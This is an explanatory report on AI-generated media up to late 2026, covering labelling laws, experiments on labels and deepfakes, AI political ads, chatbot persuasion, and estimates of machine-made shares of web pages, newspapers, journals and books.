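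Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generators must make sure that software can recognise their output as AI-generated. Those with systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with this requirement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. People who use generators professionally must label deepfakes in a way that others notice without special tools, so they can't rely on the provider's hidden mark. The law's definition of a deepfake also covers realistic fakes of places, objects and events. For obvious satire or fiction, a discreet notice is enough.

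Text needs a label only if it informs the public on a matter of public interest and nobody has taken editorial responsibility for it after a human check, which must go beyond spelling. The labelling duty doesn't apply to private individuals, so someone who posts a deepfake of a politician for fun doesn't have to label it, though the generator must still mark the file. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

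A voluntary code explains how to meet the legal requirements for marking content. According to DLA Piper (2026), it asks for at least two layers of marking on most content because no single technique meets all the requirements. These layers are signed metadata and an invisible watermark. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says that only C2PA meets the criteria for the metadata. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026).

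California's AI Transparency Act also took effect in August 2026, but the state rewrote it on 30 September. The original law covered only generators with more than a million monthly users and required them to let users add a visible label. The new version drops the user threshold and the visible label requirement, according to CalMatters (2026). Where technically feasible, makers of any publicly available generator must now put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, but not text. They must also offer a free tool for checking it.

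| | In force in early December 2026 | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| China | Visible and hidden labels; checks by platforms | |
| European Union | Hidden marks by providers; visible labels by professional users | |
| California | Hidden disclosures and free checking tools | Platform duties from January 2027; camera and phone duties from January 2028 |

Starting in 2027, BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853* will require large platforms in California to detect standard provenance records in what they distribute. This addresses the failure in the *Post*'s test more directly than Article 50, which is aimed at those who make and publish AI content. The European marking duty for older generators took effect only days ago, so there is no useful evidence yet on compliance.

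### What labels do to readers

Labels can reduce belief in accurate information. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Readers rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times the effect. Readers tended to assume that AI had written the whole article without supervision, which is often wrong.

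Labelling some images can make misleading unlabelled ones more believable. Höltervennhoff and colleagues (2025) showed claims with pictures to more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU. Labels on AI images reduced belief in false claims, but also in true ones. When some of the pictures had labels, people also found false claims with unlabelled human-made photographs more believable. A labelling system can therefore make an old photograph with a misleading caption more convincing, even if the system makes no mistakes. Indicator's audit found labels on only 30% of AI posts, so many unlabelled AI pictures could also seem more believable.

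A label may also leave the message as persuasive as before. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. Most people who were told that AI had written the arguments believed it, but the arguments changed their opinions just as much. This isn't necessarily a failure, because AI authorship doesn't make a good argument worse. Influence that persists despite a label is more worrying when the content is faked evidence. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or wrongdoing, and the video still influenced many who had read and believed a warning that it was fake.

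These experiments measured reactions to a few items over a few minutes. After months of seeing labels, people might learn what they mean or stop noticing them. But the results suggest that "made with AI" is a poor substitute for "false", because readers want to know whether to believe a claim and the label only describes the software someone used.

### Proving that real media is real

Some technologists would rather authenticate genuine recordings than mark fakes, because forgers want to remove marks while news photographers have good reason to keep their signatures. Signing also doesn't have to keep up with new generators, since more realistic fakes don't make a signature easier to forge. It could weaken the liar's dividend too, by making it harder for a politician to dismiss a genuine, signed recording as fake. Leica sold the first camera with C2PA signing in 2023, and Google's Pixel 10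 phones have signed their photos in the same way since 2025.

Most genuine recordings, however, have no signature. Older phones can't add one, and platforms often remove it. If people learn to distrust anything unsigned, they will distrust most real evidence, including footage from witnesses with cheap phones. Some witnesses also have good reason to avoid signatures. A person filming police violence may not want the file to record the device and time, even if the standard lets her leave out her name. California's 2028 rule only requires new cameras and phones to offer signing as an option, so she can still decline, but many recordings will remain unsigned.

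A false picture can also carry a valid signature. A camera can sign a genuine photograph of a staged scene, or of a screen showing a deepfake. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a photographer found that one of its cameras would sign a picture combined with an image from another source. The revocation also invalidated honest photographers' signatures.

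## Political fakes and false claims in 2025 and 2026

Only a few per cent of the election falsehoods that fact-checkers examined in 2024 involved AI. Over the next two years the tools improved, many campaigns became willing to use them, and fact-checkers came across AI-generated material far more often.

A voter may never see a political fake, may see it and not believe it, or may believe it and still vote as planned. A fake can also do damage without fooling anyone, if people who know that such fakes exist stop trusting real recordings. Most of the figures from 2025 and 2026 count how many fakes people made or saw, so they are weak evidence about belief, votes or trust. Evidence about those effects comes mainly from experiments.

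### Fact-checkers see more AI

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact suspected AI in four of its fact checks in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025, the first month after OpenAI released Sora 2. By October 2026, AI-generated falsehoods made up nearly a quarter of everything it checked, according to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026).

Fact-checkers choose what to check, so the fact that AI features in a quarter of Full Fact's work doesn't mean it features in a quarter of the falsehoods in Britain. Full Fact's staff may also have become quicker to recognise AI, or more interested in it. But those changes alone can't easily explain a nearly sevenfold rise within one organisation in eleven months.

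Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* rated the potential harm of 112 items, including videos, audio, pictures and false statements by chatbots. People in Britain had seen these items tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. The researchers judged that 94 gave a substantially false impression and 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. But they found that only 46 (41%) had substantial potential to contribute to a specific harm, such as a scam, a dangerous health decision or street violence, while the rest had little or none.

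These ratings describe the effects an item could have, and the researchers did not trace its actual effects. They also picked the examples to illustrate a range of effects, so the 41% can't be applied to AI falsehoods in general. Of the harms they list, a payment to a scammer would be much easier to confirm than a change in public attitudes, because the payment leaves a record and nobody can trace a change in attitudes to one clip.

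### The Canadian election of April 2025

For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026) collected 187,778 image posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, around the vote on the 28th. A detector they had trained on more than five million images flagged 5.9% of the pictures as deepfakes, a word they use for any AI-generated image, including an obvious joke. Many of the flagged non-political items were pictures with only an edited logo or an overlay.

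The researchers tested the detector on 1,057 real pictures and 163 AI-generated ones from the same social media data. Its sensitivity was 77.9% and its specificity 99.2%, so the correction formula gives a true share of

(0.059 + 0.992 − 1) / (0.779 + 0.992 − 1) = 0.051 / 0.771

or about 6.6%. With only 163 fakes in the test, the real sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 84%, which would put the true share between about 6.1% and 7.2%. False alarms matter more on Bluesky, where the detector flagged just 2.2% of images. If it wrongly flags 0.8% of human-made pictures there too, more than a third of the flagged ones are human work.

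Among right-leaning accounts, 9.2% of image posts were flagged, compared with 3.9% among left-leaning ones. Part of this gap arises because most of the left-leaning posts were on Bluesky, where AI images were uncommon regardless of the poster's politics. On X alone, the shares were 9.7% for right-leaning accounts and 6.5% for left-leaning ones.

Few people saw the fakes that could have done political harm. AI images made up 7.9% of the image posts on X but got 0.5% of the views, and the politically harmful ones got 0.1%. Nearly half of the flagged images were harmless political illustrations and satire, or had nothing to do with politics. The accounts that posted the most AI images mostly had modest followings.

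Realistic fabrications, which imitate news photographs or real events, were an exception. They were rare but drew more views than most other categories, apart from the harmless ones, which is some evidence that realism helps a fake succeed. The 0.1% figure may leave out some of the most viewed fakes, because the detector missed about one AI image in five and the most realistic ones may have been the hardest to catch. The study also did not cover Facebook, TikTok or private messages, or examine whether anyone believed what they saw.

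### AI advertising in the American midterms

American campaigns used AI much more openly in 2026 than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, keeps a list of ads made at least partly with AI. According to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), staff find these ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for generated images during routine monitoring. They then add an estimate of what the sponsor spent on each ad.

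| Count published | AI ads identified | Known spending |
|---|---|---|
| For the 2024 elections | | under $50,000 |
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million |
| September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million |
| October 2026 | 220 | more than $137 million |
| November 2026 | | $187 million |

The 2024 and October figures come from *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). The last figure comes from *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), which cites the journalism institute Poynter.

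Most of this money went to showing the ads rather than making them. The total includes all spending on an ad whether it fakes an opponent's speech or just replaces stock footage with a generated handshake, so the total is a poor measure of how much deception voters saw. The project thinks its count is too low because unobtrusive uses of AI are hard to spot. Total political ad spending for the cycle had passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so even the November total for AI ads is less than 3% of it.

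Republican campaigns and groups paid for 81% of the 220 ads in the October count and accounted for 88% of the spending, while Democrats paid for 12% of the ads. Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, thinks Republican consultants had less reason to fear their own voters' reaction because the party's leaders have spoken up for AI (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). Democrats largely avoided such ads and told voters that the ads showed Republicans had no regard for the truth, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP’s AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026).

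Only 27% of the ads carried a disclaimer about AI. Since the project finds some ads by searching for disclaimers, the share among all AI ads is probably lower. Federal law doesn't require a disclaimer about AI. By June 2026, more than 30 states had passed rules on AI in political advertising, most commonly a requirement to label deepfakes, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026).

In a survey of likely voters that Greenwood describes, 95% said it was unacceptable for a campaign to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. Some 84% also objected to a much milder use, generating a voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate.

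James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was one of the most frequent targets. In March the Republicans' Senate campaign committee published an ad in which an AI-generated Talarico read out posts from X. PolitiFact found that he had written the posts but never read them aloud on camera. In June Governor Greg Abbott posted a picture of what looked like a female Talarico. According to PolitiFact, Google's Gemini identified most or all of the picture as edited or generated with Google's AI. A later ad from Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, showed Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving an invented speech about God and gender.

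A viewer could mistake the March ad for real footage, but its words are real, whereas the Paxton ad puts invented words in his mouth. An ad against Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, went further and showed him laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11", according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Republicans also used AI against each other, including in an ad in a governor's race that showed a Republican candidate cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton.

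### Did the ads change votes?

Talarico won, although his side accounted for only 27% of the advertising money spent on the race in the two weeks to 11 October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). His win doesn't show that the fakes had no effect, because a candidate whose margin falls from five percentage points to three still wins. The national result is also inconclusive. Republicans ran most of the AI ads and lost heavily, but the president's party usually loses ground in midterm elections.

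After the election, NPR published *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). In the article's summary, Republican strategists said after the defeats that campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had much left to try. This is informed opinion, not a measured effect, and the strategists have some reason to blame inexperience. In September, NPR had described the ads' effect on turnout as unclear in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* (Brumfiel, 2026), and an election result can't settle that question.

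A proper test would show the AI ad to a random half of a group of voters and an ordinary attack ad with the same message to the other half. Until someone does that, the best guide is earlier research on ordinary campaign ads, which suggests that the AI ads of 2026 also had small effects.

Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin appeared to show the left-wing candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing, a case closer to what people had feared in 2019. She denied it at once and won with 63% of the vote. She had held a large lead in the polls, so the fake could have misled many people without changing the winner. Her candidacy was public, which also made the claim easier to disprove than the private conversation supposedly captured in the Slovak recording of 2023.

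### What candidates publish, and whether laws make a difference

Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, identified 12,977 candidates for federal, state and local office in the United States from 2023 to 2025. They ran AI detectors on the campaign websites, X posts and emails they could find, and flagged 7.6% of about 30,000 pieces of text and 6.1% of about 105,000 images. AI use rose significantly from 2024 to 2025 in races for the US House and state legislatures. Challengers used somewhat more AI than incumbents, whose detector scores averaged about 20% lower.

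The text figure is more reliable because the researchers used a commercial detector with a good record on passages of this kind. For images, they used a small OpenAI model and tested it on 340 pictures from Chen and colleagues' 2024 study of X, which had labelled half of them as AI-generated. The reported error rates imply that the model detected about 67% of the AI-generated pictures and wrongly flagged about 11% of the human-made ones. That false-alarm rate is higher than the 6.1% of candidates' images that the model flagged, so the true share of AI-generated images could be anywhere from close to zero to about 9%. The text figure in Chen and colleagues' study had the same problem.

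Candidates almost never disclosed their use of AI. The researchers found a disclosure on only one website and in none of the 505 X posts with images that the detector had flagged. Most of these candidates were not necessarily breaking the law, because most state laws cover only "materially deceptive" content. Under those laws, a candidate who has ChatGPT polish her biography doesn't have to mention it.

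Gueorguieva and colleagues tested whether the laws changed behaviour by comparing candidates before and after their state's law took effect, allowing for the trend in other states. They found no clear difference across all offices. Federal candidates used less AI where a law applied, by 0.035 on the study's scale, with a margin of error from 0.005 to 0.064. The estimated reduction for state candidates was 0.026, but the margin of error included zero. The comparison included only 144 municipal candidates, too few to show much.

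The federal and state estimates are close, but the state one is less certain, so they don't prove that the laws work in federal races and fail in state ones. The researchers also warn that the federal result doesn't show that the laws caused the difference in AI use. A simpler comparison in the same study points the other way, with candidates using 6% more AI in states that require disclosure and 15% more in states with a ban. The before-and-after comparison is better because states where campaigns already use a lot of AI may be more likely to pass a law.

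Companies can also block some fakes before they are made, as OpenAI and Meta did in 2024 by refusing requests for pictures of the candidates. But Xinhua reported that the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok would generate pictures matching familiar election conspiracy theories, such as election workers stuffing ballot boxes or crowds of non-citizens voting. Filters for politicians' names or faces won't catch these pictures, because the people in them are invented. Xinhua doesn't say how often the chatbots refused, so it is unclear how reliably they produce such pictures.

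### Wars and state propaganda

Fakes about wars have reached far more people than the harmful images in the Canadian study. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, found AI-generated videos of missile strikes and destroyed aircraft, the three most popular of which had more than 100 million views in total. A month earlier, during the conflict between India and Pakistan, a deepfake in which a Pakistani general appeared to admit losing two fighter jets got about 700,000 views on X.

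Forgers have an easier time during a war than during an election, because people around the world want footage of an attack within minutes, there may be little real footage, and most viewers know too little about the place or the weapons to notice mistakes. But 100 million views represent fewer than 100 million people, since one person can watch several times and on several platforms. Some of those people will also have known that the videos were fake. Old footage and clips from video games also spread in both conflicts, as they had in earlier wars.

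Governments and their supporters have used AI mainly to produce more content. Reset Tech and Check First, which investigate online manipulation, counted 230 pieces of content from the pro-Russian campaign Operation Overload in the year to June 2024 and 587 in about nine months to May 2025, more than triple the monthly rate. Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a website linked to Russian propaganda that began using OpenAI's models to rewrite articles. After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them no less persuasive than the earlier ones.

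Producing more content with AI hasn't reliably brought influence operations a larger audience. OpenAI has regularly reported on operations that used its models, and most of those it caught had attracted little attention from real people. Operations that go undetected, including those that run open-weight models, may attract more.

Propagandists may also try to reach people through chatbots by filling the web with articles for the models to find. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a Russian network called Pravda 33% of the time. Alyukov and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation. They think chatbots use such sites mainly when reliable sources haven't covered the subject. NewsGuard built its questions around the network's own claims, so its figure is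 closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary user would get.

### Are fake videos easier to believe?

Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) presented Americans with an invented scandal about a politician as a deepfake video, an audio recording or a written headline. Nearly half of those who saw the video believed it, and the audio and written versions convinced people about as often.

This supports the sceptics' argument from 2024 that realism isn't what limits deception. Still, the deepfakes convinced enough people to worry any candidate. The study's videos predate current generators, so better ones might now convince more people than a headline does. Participants also had to watch the videos, whereas a voter scrolling through a feed might have skipped them or read a reply that exposed them.

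### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

The largest effects on political opinions come from conversations with language models. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with one of 19 models, which tried to change their minds on one of more than 700 political questions. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers varied the model, its instructions and its training, and compared the results with those of a control group that no model had tried to persuade.

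The most persuasive version shifted people's views by about 16 points. Further training for persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the person's background, which many people had feared most, added less than one point. The best method was to supply a lot of facts and evidence, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A small open-weight model could be trained to be about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so an AI company's rules would not stop a determined campaign from building its own persuasive model.

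Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments during election campaigns. About two months before the 2024 American election, they assigned more than 2,300 people to talk with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The researchers calculated that the pro-Harris chatbot's effect was about four times that of political ads tested in 2016 and 2020. Before the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, chatbots moved supporters of the opposing side by about ten points. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims.

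A 3.9-point shift on this scale doesn't mean that 3.9% of people changed their vote. Someone who moves from 10 to 14, where 100 means certain support for Harris, will still vote for Trump. The participants had also agreed to have a political conversation as part of a study. Outside an experiment, a campaign would have to persuade its opponents' supporters to talk to its chatbot, and few would choose to.

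People do ask ordinary chatbots about elections, however. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation that Xinhua cites, one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and about twice as many had already read election details in an AI search summary. Only 1% called AI their most credible source. Campaigns have started trying to influence these answers. Run for Something, a left-wing group, has launched a tool that tracks language models' answers about candidates and suggests ways to change them, while a group on the right studies which sources the models cite. A popular chatbot that leaned even slightly towards one side could reach many more people than a campaign's own chatbot, and those people would not have agreed to be persuaded.

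Such conversations can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had a chatbot argue with more than 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Much as in the election experiments, the chatbot answered each person's points with specific evidence.

### Trust and the liar's dividend

Ridout worries that AI ads will tempt voters to give up on knowing what is true, and experts quoted in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) expect the ads to deepen Americans' distrust of institutions. FiftyPlusOne reports a March 2026 Marist poll in which 85% of Americans thought AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the midterms. These are predictions, and a further fall in trust wouldn't show that AI had caused it, because trust in American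 politics was falling long before image generators existed.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a political fake can lower trust in news without persuading many people. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed about 2,000 people in Britain a deepfake of Barack Obama. Versions that didn't reveal the video was fake left more people uncertain than deceived, and those who were uncertain trusted news on social media less. The experiment used only one video and measured only immediate reactions.

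Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested the liar's dividend in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned of a real politician's scandal, and some then read a statement in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. The denial won back some support, including from the other party's voters, and worked better than silence or an apology. This held when participants read about the scandal, but the denial made no reliable difference when they saw it on video.

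Chesney and Citron had feared the opposite, that convincing fakes would make video easy to deny. But the experiments took place before anyone could generate realistic video with sound on a phone, and video may become easier to deny as more people learn that this is possible. In September 2025 Donald Trump dismissed a video of someone throwing a bag from a White House window as probably AI-generated, although his press office had already treated it as genuine. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI.

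Distrust can also lead people to sources they have reason to rely on. Campante and colleagues (2025) worked with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* to give some of its readers a quiz that showed how hard it is to tell AI pictures from real ones. Those readers became more worried about misinformation and trusted the news less, including the newspaper. Yet they visited its website about 2.5% more often in the days that followed, and five months later fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions. They were already paying for a newspaper with a good reputation, and people who don't have such a source may believe less of everything.

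## How much published text, music and imagery was machine-made by 2026

In August 2026, about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was higher among new articles and lower on the sites that others link to most. In 2022 Europol, the European Union's police agency, had estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). On one music service, more than a third of new tracks were made by AI, but AI music accounted for only about half a per cent of listening. The machine-made share therefore depends on whether one counts what people publish or what they read, watch and hear.

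### The October 2026 web study

Visokay and colleagues analysed 5,118,347 pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, the public web archive, covering January 2019 to August 2026. They sorted websites into six tiers by how many well-connected sites link to them, sampled sites from each tier and pages from each site, then weighted the results to represent the whole archive. They counted a page as machine-made if a language model had generated or revised its text.

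The researchers tested five detectors and used two, Open Pangram on every page and Binoculars on pages containing English. Open Pangram makes many mistakes on ordinary web pages. Among pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of those in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language, and nearly all of these were false alarms. To correct for these errors, the researchers adjusted the counts with a statistical model, a more elaborate version of the correction formula from medicine. They took the model's false-alarm rate from the old pages and its rate of missed AI text from collections of text whose origin was known.

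The estimate for August 2026 is 23.6%, with a margin of error of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| On the best-connected sites | 11.6% |
| On the least-connected sites | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
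| No English | 17.0% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
| .org addresses | 14.6% |
| .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| .gov addresses | 5.8% |

The best-connected tier includes the Internet Archive, Harvard and the *Financial Times*, while the least-connected sites include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The two least-connected tiers contain 99% of sites and about 70% of pages, and account for 79% of the growth since December 2021. A small firm that could never afford a copywriter can now fill its site in an afternoon, while a university or newspaper has editors and a reputation to protect.

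The margin of error makes the 23.6% look more certain than it is. Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged, so the result depends almost entirely on Open Pangram. Its error rates may have changed since 2021 as new generators appeared. Visokay and colleagues assumed that the rates changed only once, and different versions of that assumption gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. But when they let the false-alarm rate keep changing in a small pilot, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on the settings. A rise in flagged pages could come from more AI text or more false alarms, and the flags alone can't show which, so the faster growth since January 2025 is also uncertain.

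The figure for pages without English is the least reliable. Open Pangram detected only 36% of the machine-made text in a non-English test set, and that text came from generators of around 2023. The ranking of the tiers and of the main types of address stayed the same in every realistic version of the model.

The study does not measure how much of a page AI wrote, so a plumber's page on which ChatGPT tidied two paragraphs may count the same as a page it wrote entirely. The study excludes apps, anything behind a login and pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, so its results don't cover individual social media posts. It also doesn't measure how often people read each page. A person clicking links at random would spend about 30% of the time on the best-connected tier, which holds only about 4% of the pages, so the AI share of what people read is probably lower than the AI share of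 pages.

### Why other estimates differ

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) also used Common Crawl and Open Pangram in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, but found signs of AI on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, less than a third of the 32.8% in the other study. Much of the difference comes from very short pages, which their Pew study included. Visokay and colleagues calculated that with Pew's wider selection of pages, their detector would flag roughly 13% to 19%. They say this range brackets Pew's 10%, but all of it is higher.

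Pew also published the share of flagged pages without correcting for the detector's errors. Its detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If it also detected 72% of AI pages, as Open Pangram did in one of the other study's tests, the correction formula would raise Pew's 10% to about 13%. This estimate is rough because the two studies set the detector's threshold differently, but it suggests that Pew's figure is too low.

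Counts of new material are much higher. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* reports that AI wrote most of the text in 49.9% of English-language articles published in the first quarter of 2026. Graphite, a marketing agency, ran three commercial detectors on 55,400 articles and averaged the results. Each detector wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of articles published before ChatGPT's release. The AI-written share reached 36% within a year of the release and 48% within two, and has stayed near 50% since early 2025.

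In Pew Research Center's July 2026 sample, 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed signs of AI. That figure includes pages from the early months, when few people used the tools, and pages other than articles. According to Pew's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date that software can read, and those pages are not a random selection.

### How a flat share of new articles fits a rising total

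The AI share of all pages can keep rising after the AI share of new ones has stopped. Suppose that 15% of pages are AI-made, that people replace a fifth of all pages each year, and that half of the new ones are AI-made. Out of 100 pages, 80 remain, of which 12 are AI-made, and 10 of the 20 new ones are AI-made too. Next year's share is 22%. If p is this year's share, r the fraction of pages replaced and n the AI share of new pages, then

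next year's share = (1 − r) × p + r × n

With the same numbers, the share reaches 27.6% the year after and 32.1% the year after that. It approaches 50% but never passes it.

Growth slows in this example, from 7 points to 5.6 and then 4.5, whereas Visokay and colleagues found that it sped up. The AI share of new articles was still climbing in 2023 and 2024, which explains part of the difference. But if that share has been flat since early 2025, something else must have changed. Shops and small businesses may have started using AI for pages that Graphite doesn't count as articles, or website owners may be replacing pages faster. A change in the detector's errors could also make growth appear to speed up.

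### Whole sites, and what search engines show

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counted websites whose text is mostly machine-made with little human input. It judged each site on 15 pages, because a detector that errs on one page is usually right about most of a site's pages, and it wrongly flagged only 0.12% of human-written sites. Mostly machine-made sites made up 2.0% of those first archived in late 2022, 25.0% of those first archived in the first half of 2025, and 20.9% of those first archived from January to July 2026.

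That fall may not be real. In September 2026 the researchers made 67 sites with the website builder Wix, and their free detector missed all of them. A commercial detector identified every one, but using it on 100,000 sites would have cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for the free one.

About 80% of the mostly machine-made sites had a clear way of making money, compared with 60% of the others. One group of 18 sites sent their advertising income to the same account. Each covered a narrow subject such as eggs, credited everything to one invented author, and had between 8,000 and 26,000 posts. With that many pages, the owner needs only a few visitors to each. Some older sites had also switched to mostly machine-made text, He and Govindan found. A site about hacky sack had lapsed into an empty placeholder, and later reappeared with advice on injuries.

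Search results are closer to what people see. The researchers searched Bing for 10,000 how-to questions in 2025, and 13.6% of the sites they could classify in the results were mostly machine-made. Graphite's result for Google is almost the same. Humans wrote 86% of the articles in Google's top results and 82% of the articles that chatbots cited, according to Particle.news' *Study Finds AI-Written Articles Now Roughly Equal Human Output Online*.

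But the two teams interpret similar numbers differently. Graphite concludes that AI articles largely fail to appear in Google, since they make up half of new articles but only 14% of top results. He and Govindan conclude that Bing hardly penalises machine-made sites, whose median position was 12th, against 11th for other sites. Graphite's comparison is a little unfair, because it sets new articles against search results that also include old pages. The growth rates in the October study imply that about 16% of English pages contained AI text in January 2025, which is close to the 14% share of top results.

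These counts exclude chatbot answers and the AI summaries above search results, which are among the most widely read AI text but aren't pages that Common Crawl can archive. Six in ten American adults say they read the summaries. So people may be reading more AI text than the page counts suggest, even if the pages they visit contain less of it than the average page.

### Newspapers

For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran Pangram's commercial detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. It flagged 9.1% of them, 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing. Some of the researchers work for Pangram, but the detector flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, so false alarms can explain very little of the result.

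The share was 1.7% in papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% in smaller ones. AI text therefore probably makes up less than 9.1% of what the average reader sees, but people in a town with one understaffed local paper may see much more. Weather reports had the highest rate of any subject, at 28%. The rate was 31% for articles in languages other than English, most of which were in Spanish.

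At *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, the detector flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces in the summer of 2025 and 0.7% of other articles. Guest writers such as politicians and executives wrote much of the flagged opinion work, while regular columnists hardly used AI. Counting articles understates how much of this writing people read, because a senator's article reaches a far larger audience than a small-town weather report.

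Readers usually can't tell when an article was made with AI. Russell and colleagues examined 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and only seven disclosed AI use. They also fact-checked 100 articles that the detector had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human. They found at least one false or invented claim in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and 5 of the human-labelled ones. AI may not have caused the whole difference, because papers that publish unedited AI text may also have fewer people checking facts.

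### Scientific papers

*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used an AI-text detector on 7,251 articles in *JAMA Network Open*, a leading medical journal. The share flagged as more than 10% AI-generated rose from zero in January 2022 to 11.3% in March 2025. The detector had flagged up to 2.2% of articles in some months before AI writing tools became popular, so a few of the later flags are probably false alarms too.

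The journal has a policy on disclosing AI use, but only 6 of the 195 flagged articles (3.1%) disclosed any. Nine other articles disclosed AI help with writing but were not flagged, either because the authors had used it lightly or because the detector missed it. The true share of articles with some AI help could therefore be well above 11%. Commentaries had the highest rate of any article type, and global health had the highest rate of any subject. The global health rate is possibly higher because more authors in that field write English as a second language, and they may get more help from AI or the detector may misjudge their own writing.

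Researchers can also estimate the AI share of a large collection without judging any single paper. Suppose "delve" appears in 1 of every 1,000 human-written abstracts and 50 of every 1,000 AI-written ones. If it appears in 10 of every 1,000 new abstracts, the AI share is (10 − 1) / (50 − 1), or about 18%. Actual studies use many words at once. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, 2025) cites one such estimate for 2024, which found AI-modified text in 17.5% of computer science papers and 5% of mathematics papers. It also cites an estimate of at least 13.5% for biomedical abstracts. These methods can't distinguish using AI to polish English from using it to write the argument, and they count an unread paper the same as one that doctors rely on.

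### Books and stock images

No reliable figure exists for the share of books that AI has written. Since September 2023 Amazon has required people who use its self-publishing service to disclose AI-generated text, but it doesn't pass this information on to customers. It also limited each account to three new titles a day, which suggests it was receiving a large number of them. Originality.ai, which sells a detector, tested 558 books on herbal remedies that appeared on Amazon in the first nine months of 2025 and judged 82% of them likely to be AI-written. Cheap health guides are an obvious target for mass production, so the figure can't be applied to novels or biographies.

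Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found that the number of new books on Amazon roughly tripled as language models spread, while the average new book attracted less interest. A large increase in titles can therefore add little to what people read. It can still do harm in a subject like herbal medicine, where a book may give the wrong dose and the buyer may have no one else to ask.

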